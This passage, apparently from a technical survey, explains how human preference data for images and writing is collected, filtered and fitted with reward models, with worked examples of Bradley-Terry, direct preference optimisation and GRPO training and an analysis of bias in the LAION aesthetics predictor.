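
Large datasets often mix several kinds of judge. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images. They had newer generators make pictures from about 104,000 prompts in an older dataset. They also collected 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet and used model-written captions of them as prompts, so that people could compare generated images with real photographs. Finally, they took 331,955 images from users of Midjourney, an image generator, along with each user's pick out of four. Each pick implies that the user preferred the chosen picture to each of the other three, but it doesn't show how the user would have ranked those three.

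For the first two parts, Ma and colleagues screened their annotators. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and candidates had to match the artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A person who guessed would pass less than 1% of the time. But the artists agreed on only about 80% of their judgments, and someone who generally matches their labels 80% of the time would fail more than a third of the time. Such a test removes careless people but also some careful people whose taste differs from the artists'.

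Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs with a clear result. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the older dataset. The screening probably raised agreement. The wider range of images, from the output of weak early generators to excellent photographs, would also have raised it, as a wider range did with Hönekopp's faces.

The reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on this data picked the preferred image in 76.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 65.6% for the best older model they tested. The older models were trained on other datasets, so part of that advantage comes from testing the new model on the kind of pairs it was trained on.

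Asking for a ranking produces more comparisons per task. One annotator ranked each group of four images in the training data for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). Each ranking of four implies six comparisons, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons. The six are not independent, because misplacing one image can make three of them wrong. Ten people judged each group in the test set. Using more annotators there is sensible, since errors in training labels partly cancel out over many groups, while errors in test labels make the measured accuracy unreliable.

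AI models are the cheapest annotators. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model for posters but found that graphic design made up only 9.9% of Ma and colleagues' dataset. They had three large models judge pairs of posters and used the models' consensus to build a set of 70,000 comparisons without human annotators. The models tended to favour whichever poster came first, so each model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

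This precaution matters because the order of the images can change a model's choice. When Bai and colleagues reversed the order, one small model changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs and a much larger model on 25.5%. But reversing the order can't correct a preference that all the models share, such as a preference for glossy images. Lai and colleagues also used Ma and colleagues' reward model to help select the film posters, so that model's preferences influenced the new data too. They did test the result with human judgments, which is the minimum check a developer needs when training on AI labels.

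### Professional writers' edits

Experts cost more than crowds, but they can improve an item as well as judge it. Chakrabarty and colleagues built their reward model for writing from 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models. Expert writers edited the paragraphs, typically making about eight changes to each. The paragraphs also came with quality scores from 1 to 10 from before and after editing.

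Each edited paragraph therefore provides two ratings and one comparison, with the edited version as the winner. Both versions tell the same story or make the same point, so a model can't do well just by learning which subjects people like. This design also avoids forcing a choice between two bad texts, because the expert produces a better one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these paragraphs to compare training on ratings with training on comparisons from the same source. They tested the models on 4,729 pairs of texts from five datasets and averaged the accuracy over the five. A fairly small model reached 67.7% after training on comparisons, 73.4% on ratings and 74.3% on both. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, reached 57.6%, 47.9% and 60.6% respectively. Both models did best when trained on both formats, but they differed on which format worked better alone. This makes me doubt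 that Xu and colleagues' preference for ratings would hold for every system.

Results average 74.3% but differ widely between the five datasets. The table compares the small model's results with those of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that was not trained to judge quality.

| Texts in each pair | Who judged them | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person, one by AI | Experts | 99.8% | 100.0% |
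| Long stories, some by people and some by AI | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Both by people | Experts | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Both by AI, from a public chatbot-voting site | Crowd | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The detector averaged 65.0%, slightly more than the best untrained language model tested. So a model can do fairly well on this benchmark just by recognising AI prose and marking it down. Training on this data would encourage that, because the losing paragraph was always the unedited AI version. But the reward model must have learned something more, since it also reached 67.3% on pairs where people wrote both texts.

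It did no better than guessing on the crowd's votes, and none of the models tested reached 60%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgments are broader and noisier. The crowd and experts may also want different things, as the two clusters of readers in Marco and colleagues' study did. Either way, a model trained on professional edits is a poor choice for predicting a general audience's votes.

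The researchers then tested the reward model on new writing. They took 100 drafts by language models, generated 20 edited versions of each, and had the reward model pick the best. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the reward model's choice, with three writers judging each set. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original.

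Across all pairs, the writers preferred the version the model scored higher 66% of the time. Individual writers agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could use the gap between scores to decide when to trust the model and when to ask a person.

The writers earned $100 for every ten sets, so the 300 rankings cost about $3,000. At that price, a developer can afford experts for a test set or a thousand training examples, but not for a million comparisons.

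### Votes on Reddit

Votes, clicks and citation counts cost almost nothing to collect, and the people who produce them aren't changing their behaviour for a researcher. But a story can get more votes for reasons other than quality, such as being seen sooner or having a popular author. Fein and colleagues accounted for some of these reasons when they turned upvotes on r/WritingPrompts into comparisons between stories.

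They first removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, since a handful of votes says little. They also removed stories under 50 words and those over 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 1,500 words. They then paired stories written for the same prompt and applied three rules:

- The gap in votes had to be at least 25% of the winner's total.
- The winner had to be the later of the two stories. An earlier story has longer to collect votes, so a later one that still beats it probably did so on merit.
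- Longer and shorter stories had to win equally often. Before this step, the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs. The researchers sorted pairs by the difference in length and removed some until the two sides balanced.

An invented example shows what these rules do. Four people answer the same prompt:

| Story | Posted after the prompt | Upvotes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1 hour | 60 | 900 |
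| Robot | 2 hours | 20 | 500 |
| Dragon | 4 hours | 90 | 700 |
| Ghost | 7 hours | 66 | 900 |

All four are long enough and have enough votes, and they make six pairs:

| Winner and loser | Gap as share of winner's votes | Was the winner later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon over Letter | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | Yes | Keep |
| Dragon over Robot | 70 ÷ 90 = 78% | Yes | Keep |
| Ghost over Robot | 46 ÷ 66 = 70% | Yes | Keep for now |
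| Ghost over Letter | 6 ÷ 66 = 9% | Yes | Drop, gap too small |
| Letter over Robot | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% | No | Drop, winner had longer |
| Dragon over Ghost | 24 ÷ 90 = 27% | No | Drop, winner had longer |

The last step is to balance the lengths. Dragon is 200 words shorter than Letter and 200 words longer than Robot, so those two pairs balance each other. Ghost is 400 words longer than Robot, and no other pair has a winner 400 words shorter than the loser. If these four stories were the whole dataset, we would have to drop that pair too. In a real dataset, a pair from another prompt could balance it.

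The rules reduce six possible pairs to two, and some of the discarded pairs may have been correct. For example, Letter got three times as many votes as Robot, and a one-hour head start probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The rules also discard the comparison a developer would most like to have, between Dragon and Ghost, the two most popular stories.

Fein and colleagues tested whether filtering justified discarding so much data. They trained a small model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and its accuracy levelled off at about 65%. A second model, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length, levelled off at about 70%. A model trained on the fully filtered set of only 43,827 pairs did better than both. The test pairs had gone through the same filters, which gave this third model an advantage, but the second model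 also strongly preferred longer stories, which shows that the extra data had taught it to treat length as a sign of quality.

The filtered training stories all date from before 2023, and the 2,480 test pairs come from 2023 onwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the untrained judge that reached 73% on these pairs, compared with 78% for the best trained models. It scored lower even though the researchers tried several prompts for the untrained models, including some that asked directly which story would get more upvotes. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58%. The best trained model was a Llama of the same size, so training on the Reddit data raised its accuracy by about 20 points. The untrained judges were models from early 2025 or before, and current ones may have narrowed the gap.

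Upvotes reflect the taste of Reddit users, who are reportedly more often male, educated and middle-aged than the general population. People also upvote for social reasons, such as to encourage a writer. Filtering by time and length does not correct either problem.

Fein and colleagues recruited 46 people in the United States and Britain to test whether the model's rankings would hold for other readers. Between 10 and 13 people judged each of the 40 pairs of AI-written stories, and readers chose the story the model ranked higher 57% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the Reddit stories, predicted their choices no better than chance.

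The trained model learned something that held for new readers and new stories, but those readers still disagreed with it about 40% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the change from Reddit users judging human writing to paid readers judging AI writing. Some must also come from readers disagreeing with each other, which no model with one ranking for everyone could remove.

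## Fitting a model to the judgments

A few dozen judgments are too few to train a model on, but they fit in a prompt. With a few hundred, a developer can train a small layer on top of an existing network, and with thousands, retraining the whole network becomes worthwhile. Ratings and comparisons need different training objectives.

### Putting examples in a prompt

The simplest method involves no training. A developer describes the task to a general-purpose language model, shows it a few items with people's judgments of them, and asks it to judge a new item. The model returns a score, a choice or a critique, depending on the request.

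The examples may help less than expected. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 29 grading tasks, such as rating the coherence of a summary. Adding one example for each possible grade, chosen from items on which people had agreed, raised average agreement with people by 0.8% for one model and 1.1% for another, but lowered it by 1.4% for the third. Newer models may make better use of examples.

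The same researchers also used their labels to correct the models' answers afterwards. For each grade a model gave, they found the grade people had most often given to the same items and substituted it. On one medical task, the models often answered "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical", and the correction raised Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse from 6% to 80%. Claude's average gain over all 29 tasks was 117%, but nearly nine-tenths of that came from two tasks on which it had started at about 5%. Its rise from 42% to 53% at rating answers to questions is probably more typical. The correction only changes how a model uses the scale, so it can't separate two stories to which the model gave the same grade.

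Examples may help more when they share a prompt with the item being judged. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave AI judges people's annotations of responses to the same prompt and asked whether a new response leaked private information. The judges then agreed more with one another and with carefully checked labels. For fiction, the judge could see how readers rated other stories written for the same prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) is more sceptical and cites mixed evidence on whether judges take in new information from their prompts at all.

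The wording of the question matters too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared language models as judges before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better. But when asked which story was more creative, all the post-trained judges failed a check that the original models passed. A developer with fewer than about a hundred judgments should therefore use most of them to test different prompts.

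### Training a small layer on a pretrained network

A network trained for another purpose already represents images or text as lists of numbers, called features. A developer can keep that network unchanged and train a small layer that turns the features into a score. Training only this layer takes far fewer labels than training a whole network.

Bethi and colleagues trained a small network on the average ratings of 140 paintings. Its inputs were 2,048 features of each painting, extracted by ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. For paintings of recognisable scenes, the small network explained 34% of the variation in average beauty ratings and 43% of the variation in liking. It had about 1.2 million adjustable weights and could easily have memorised 140 ratings, so Bethi and colleagues penalised large weights and switched off a random quarter of the units in two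 of its layers at each training step.

For text, developers usually add a single linear layer to a language model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*. The model processes the whole text, and the layer computes a weighted sum of the features at the final position. Developers can train only this layer or train the entire language model with it, as Fein and colleagues did for Reddit stories. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once because reward models quickly overfit.

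Training the entire model can also make it worse at tasks it could already do. Ma and colleagues had trained their image reward model on more than a million comparisons, starting from a vision-language model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models. Training had raised accuracy on a separate set of human preferences from 57% to 67%, but had lowered accuracy at identifying which of two captions correctly described a picture from 89% to 77%. Some of these captions differed only in the number of objects or their positions.

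Su and colleagues think this happens because the two images in an ordinary comparison differ in many ways, so a model can often pick the winner from its style without checking what the picture shows. Training fewer of the weights prevented only a little of the loss. They had more success by adding pairs in which the image was the same and only the caption differed, so the model could not use style to choose between them. Another approach added no layer and instead trained the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image is a good picture of the prompt. That preserved most of the model's visual understanding but made it about two percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences.

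### Predicting the average rating

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For ratings, the simplest loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. If a model has to give one score for the invented horror story, which six readers rated 9, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 6, the squared loss is smallest at the mean, 5.5. The absolute loss, which uses the size of the difference without squaring it, is smallest at the median, 5, and gives Ana's 9 less influence. The choice of loss matters less when the training labels are already averages of several readers' ratings.

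Regression suits data filtering because its scores are on the same scale people used to rate the examples. If that scale runs from 1 to 10, a developer can keep every photograph that scores above 6 and know roughly what that cutoff means.

A language model that writes its scores as text needs a different loss. In ordinary text training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the correct score is 5, predicting 4 is therefore no better than predicting 1. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PortraitAes*, dealt with this by adding a second stage of training with a reward that falls smoothly as the error grows:

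reward = exp(−(predicted − reference)² ÷ 2σ²)

The constant σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the score's error grows. With σ = 1, a score that is off by one point gets a reward of 0.61, one that is off by two gets 0.14, and one that is off by four gets almost nothing.

This reward still scores each portrait separately, so small errors in the scores can put similar portraits in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues therefore added a reward for ranking pairs of portraits correctly, leaving out pairs whose reference scores were too close. On a difficult set of similar portraits, this raised the correlation with the reference scores by 0.04, to 0.83. That correlation partly measures agreement with another AI model, because a large model produced the reference scores using experts' written criteria, and experts then checked them.

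### Predicting the whole spread of ratings

Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 2 and the other half give it a 9, while another photograph gets equal numbers of 5s and 6s. Both average 5.5, so a regression model trained on average scores learns to score them alike. A model that predicts the share of votes at each score can tell them apart.

The best-known early example is NIMA, which Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar published in 2018. They trained a network on AVA's photographs to predict the share of voters giving each score from 1 to 10. They measured error with a form of the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. In the example, turning the second photograph's votes into the first's means moving half of them from 5 to 2 and the other half from 6 to 9. Each vote moves three points,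 so the distance is 3. Unlike the ordinary loss for predicting categories, this one penalizes a prediction less for being off by one point than for being off by several.

The method needs many votes per item, since a panel of five gives only a rough idea of the spread. A wide spread doesn't show whether voters have different tastes or are just inconsistent. It also doesn't show which voters liked the picture; that requires models of individuals and groups. But a developer can use the spread to spot a divisive picture before a filter discards it for having a middling average.

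### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons have no score to predict, so the model has to find scores that would explain the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each item a positive strength *p* and assumes that A beats B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = *p*<sub>A</sub> ÷ (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>)

A neural network naturally produces scores that can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the score. Dividing the top and bottom by *e*<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> gives:

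P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the gap is 0 and approaches 100% as the gap grows. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 choices. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so the gap between their scores is ln 4 = 1.39. If B beats C in 7 of 10, the gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The gaps add up, so A scores 2.23 above C. The model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. In this way, a few comparisons per item can rank a large collection.

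To train a network, the developer chooses the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of many probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss. For one comparison:

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

Suppose A and B both start with a score of 0, and a reader chooses A. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the step size times 1 minus the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. With a step size of 0.1, each score changes by 0.1 × 0.5, so A moves to 0.05 and B to −0.05. The model now gives A a probability of 0.525, and the loss falls to 0.64.

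The pushes balance when the predictions match the data. At a gap of 1.39, the model gives A an 80% chance of winning, so another win for A pushes each score by 0.2, while a win for B pushes each by 0.8 in the other direction. Eight wins and two losses for A therefore cancel out. If A wins all ten comparisons, nothing offsets those wins, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. For pairs, Bethi and colleagues instead used the hinge loss, which stops pushing the scores apart once the winner is one point ahead.

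In a real reward model, a training step changes the weights rather than changing the scores directly. In a linear layer, each weight changes in proportion to how much the two items differ in the corresponding feature. Comparing two equally funny stories doesn't change the weight for humour. If the winner is longer, the weight for length goes up, whether or not length affected the reader's choice.

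The method also has versions for other kinds of data. For Llama 2, Meta's developers required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when annotators strongly preferred one, but they dropped this for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much. For a ranking of several items, the Plackett-Luce model treats the judge as picking the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. In the example, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 28 to 7 to 3. A comes first with probability 28/38, or 74%, and B then beats C 70% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 52%. When a user picks one image out of four without ranking the rest, the model uses only the probability of the first pick.

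Scores trained this way have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. If people only ever compared stories written for the same prompt, the data doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. A rule such as "keep everything that scores above 2" may then favour some prompts arbitrarily. Regression is safer for setting such a cutoff, and a Bradley-Terry model is better suited to ranking several outputs for one prompt.

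### Where one scale fails

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single scale explains every choice. The six invented readers show how this can fail. They prefer the comic story to the family story by 4 to 2, and the family story to the horror story by 4 to 1, with Chloe undecided. Adding the two score gaps implied by these votes predicts that 89% will prefer the comic story to the horror story. Only 67% do, because the readers who dislike the comic story differ from the others in more than their taste for comedy. Ana wants horror, and the editors care about other things.

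A model fitted to all three pairs has to compromise:

| Pair | Readers who chose the first | Best prediction from one scale |
|---|---|---|
| Comic over family | 67% | 58% |
| Family over horror | 80% | 69% |
| Comic over horror | 67% | 76% |

The model still gets all three winners right, so its pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The second assumption is that preferences contain no cycles. A group can have circular preferences even when each member is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks the stories comic, family, horror from best to worst, another ranks them family, horror, comic, and a third ranks them horror, comic, family. Two of the three prefer comic to family, two prefer family to horror, and two prefer horror to comic. No set of scores can reproduce this, because each story would have to score higher than the next around the cycle. The best fit gives all three stories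 the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is also what it would predict if the readers had no preferences.

More comparisons from the same readers would not help. Lambert relates the difficulty to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions.

A gap can also have more than one cause. An 8-to-2 result could mean that two readers in ten firmly prefer B, or that every reader picks B a fifth of the time by mistake. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases a gap of 1.39. One scale is still a good approximation of taste if most readers agree about most pairs, and a developer can check this by comparing the model's predicted percentages with real votes.

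### Training the generator directly

A developer who only wants a better generator may not need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator directly on the comparisons. It has since become standard enough that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes a chapter on it.

The method starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the average reward while keeping the generator close to its original version. A constant, β, sets how heavily to penalise moving away. For any given reward *r*, the generator that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

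new probability of a text = original probability × *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> ÷ a constant for the prompt

Solving for the reward gives:

*r* = β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant for the prompt

Any generator trained from the original therefore implies a score for every text, namely how much more probable the text has become. The developer puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the unknown constant cancels because both texts in a pair answer the same prompt. Training then makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other than it was under the original generator.

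Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of story A and halved the probability of story B. The ratio between them has grown by a factor of 4, so the implied gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, which corresponds to readers choosing A 53% of the time. To match readers who chose A in 8 of 10 cases, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. If A is 700 tokens long, making each token only about 2% more probable would be enough.

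This needs the same comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model, and access to the generator's weights. It avoids training a second model and then sampling and scoring new texts throughout the generator's training. But the generator learns only from texts already in the dataset, which may resemble its own writing less and less as it improves. The loss also depends only on the ratio, so it can fall while both texts become less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls faster. And since the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, disagreement and cycles cause the same problems as before. Someone who wants to filter data or rank the outputs of several generators will usually still want a separate reward model.

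### Training a judge that writes its verdict

The simplest generative judge writes only "A" or "B", and a developer can train it to imitate the human labels. On Fein and colleagues' Reddit data, this worked about as well as a Bradley-Terry model, with 78% accuracy. Models with 1 billion parameters did nearly as well as ones several times larger.

A judge that reasons first is harder to train, because a human label usually comes with no reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning gets round this by letting the judge write its own. Tong and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for their judge of scientific papers. It works like this:

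1. The judge reads a pair and writes several answers, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
2. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not.
3. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. It limits the size of each change and penalises moving far from the original model.

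If 6 of 8 verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only 2 of the 8 are correct, each correct verdict gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A verdict with the rarer outcome in its group always has a larger effect than one with the more common outcome. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

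Tong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the judge picked the same paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6%, but the test had only 1,000 pairs, too few to show a clear difference between the two. The smallest model improved from 5.3% to 61.9%. It probably scored so low before training because it kept choosing the paper in the same position. Accuracy also rose steadily with more training data, although few other fields have so many labelled pairs.

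With less data, it helps to train the judge to imitate written reasoning first. *Rewarding Creativity* started with just over 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had labelled without giving reasons. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain and judge each pair in both orders, and kept the explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. This left explanations for about 1,400 pairs, which the judge first learned to imitate. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining human labels, plus extra pairs on which several large models agreed.

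On 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest judge reached 63.1% accuracy with imitation alone and 68.3% after reinforcement learning. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model reached 54.1%, barely better than guessing. These results suggest that written reasoning helps, but when Fein and colleagues trained their generative judge to copy explanations written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

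Differences between the two studies could explain this. Fein and colleagues never rewarded the reasoning for reaching the right verdict, so their judge may have learned to sound like GPT-4.1 without judging any better. They also had 43,827 pairs labelled by readers' votes, which may be enough for a model to learn the readers' taste without describing it in words. The extra pairs in *Rewarding Creativity* reflected the taste of large AI models, and its Bradley-Terry model was so close to chance that it was easy to beat. A developer with tens of thousands of human comparisons should therefore try the Bradley-Terry model first, since it also takes much less compute to run.

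Most of the improvement can come from the imitation stage. Bai and colleagues trained their image judge to write a checklist for each picture, answer each item yes or no, and then give a score. Imitating checked examples of this process raised the judge's accuracy on generated images from 58.9% to 70.1%. Reinforcement learning on pairs then added only 1.1 points.

Rewarding only the verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning, because a judge choosing between two options can give a bad reason and still be right half the time. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely ends in the right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to correct this using critiques written by people. They trained a second model to list the points a good critique of a particular pair should make and check which ones the judge had covered. A critique that gets three points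 right, misses one and misstates another scores 0.67 out of 1. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is correct, so that it isn't rewarded for a plausible defence of the wrong answer.

When every verdict in a group is wrong, Li and colleagues show the judge the list of points it missed or misstated, without telling it the answer, and let it try again. If the second attempt is correct, the judge can learn from the contrast with the wrong ones. On all seven benchmarks, including Fein and colleagues' Reddit stories, judges trained this way did better than judges rewarded only for their verdicts. The method needed human critiques for 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs. Someone starting a new collection could ask annotators to explain their choice in a sentence or two for a fifth of the pairs, which is far easier than gathering explanations later.

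## Modelling individuals and groups instead of an average

Suppose ten people choose between an ornate design and a plain one for a series of objects. Six always choose the ornate design and four always choose the plain one. A pooled model, trained on everyone's choices together, will learn that ornate designs usually win and predict them every time. It will be right about 60% of the choices but always wrong about the same four people. A model trained on who made each choice as well can predict all ten people's choices correctly.

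A model trained on pooled judgments learns nothing useful when people are evenly split. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward model trained on both users' preferences gives the two answers about the same score.

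A personal model can start from what the developer already knows about other people. Suppose the developer knows about the two groups, and people choose against their own taste 10% of the time. A newcomer who picks one plain design then has an 86% chance of belonging to the plain group, and a second plain choice raises that to 98%. Real tastes differ in many more ways, so learning them takes more choices.

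### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

Developers who download a finished scorer often don't know whose judgments it learned. For *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated the LAION aesthetics predictor, which developers have used to choose training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor on his own from three collections:

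| Images | Number | Who scored them | Average scores per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA photographs | 255,530 | Members of DPChallenge | 210 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Logos and other images with text | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Each image counted once in training, so one volunteer's score could count as much as the average of 210 votes. About 300 people supplied the scores for 40% of the images. The scores also measured different things, since DPChallenge members judged photographs within a contest theme and the volunteers judged each picture on its own. Schuhmann said in a video that he chose the mix of data by his own "subjective taste".

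LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. About 625,000 of these, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high-quality images. Twenty-five websites, including several where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, supplied 52% of this top set.

Captions mentioning women, Christians, Hindus or Buddhists appeared in the top set more often than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims appeared less often. These results describe captions, which often leave out what the writer takes for granted. Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be why captions mentioning Europeans were less common in the top set than captions mentioning Asians or Africans.

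The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 received 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 showed African, Egyptian or Islamic works. The table gives the results for seven of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
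| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues call this pattern an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores art by white, western tastes. They add that the pattern may arise partly because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures. From the table, this seems to account for most of the gap. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as the African, American and Oceanian department, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest of all. At European sculpture's rate, only about one image from the African, Egyptian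 and Islamic departments combined would be expected to reach 6.5, so it is not surprising that none did. A larger share of Islamic art than of European sculpture reached the lower cutoff of 6.

A bias against non-western pictures could still exist. Testing for it would require comparing paintings with paintings, but these departments mix pictures with objects. Whatever the cause, a filter set at 6.5 would discard nearly all of the museum's African, Egyptian and Islamic art.

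The preference for realism is clearer, because it also appears among mostly western painters. In a second collection, of 81,444 artworks, the predictor scored 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, including Paris street scenes, at least 6.5, but only one of 762 works by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues conclude that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name than "aesthetics" for what the predictor measures.

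### Ways to model separate tastes

One way to personalise a model is to give each user a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns along with its other weights. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 70,000 ratings that some 200 people gave to AI-generated pictures. The model predicts a user's rating from features of the picture and its prompt, the user's vector, and details such as the user's age and nationality.

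A new user has no vector, so the model makes one from the vectors of similar users. It averages the features of 15 pictures the new user has rated, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. It then finds the five existing users with the most similar averages and combines their vectors.

For new users, this model picked the higher-rated of two pictures 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for Ma and colleagues' pooled reward model and 51.1% for the LAION predictor. Some of the two-point gain may not come from personalisation, because only the new model had trained on this collection. The researchers also tested it on pairs about which users disagreed, where any pooled model would be right about half the time. It was right 61.4% of the time for users it had trained on but only 55.2% for new ones, so 15 ratings from a new user gave it little information about how that person's taste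 differed from other people's.

Another method scores every item on the same set of qualities and learns how much weight each person gives to each quality, as Fan and colleagues did for their quantum researchers. Suppose an ornate design scores 3 for ornament and 1 for colour, while a plain one scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 1 for ornament and 0.5 for colour values the ornate design at 3.5 and the plain one at 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the ornate design 82% of the time. Someone with the same weight for colour but −1 for ornament values the ornate design at −2.5 and the plain one at 0, and chooses the ornate design 8% of the time.

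Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, applied this method to real users' choices between generated images. They started with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and moods, but a few dozen choices are not enough to estimate 512 weights. They therefore compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions and trained one shared network to score every image on them. Each user then needs only 50 weights:

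user's weights = average weights + personal difference

Training penalises large personal differences, so the weights stay near the average until a user's choices give a good reason to move them.

The researchers tested this on the 631 most active users in Stability AI's *Pick-a-Pic*, a public collection of choices between AI-generated images. They kept 50 choices from each user for testing and grouped the users by how many choices were left for training: 66 users had 11–20, 55 had 21–30, 120 had 31–60, and 390 had more than 60. Personal weights were more accurate than shared weights in every group, by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points. For users with 31–60 training choices, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.1%.

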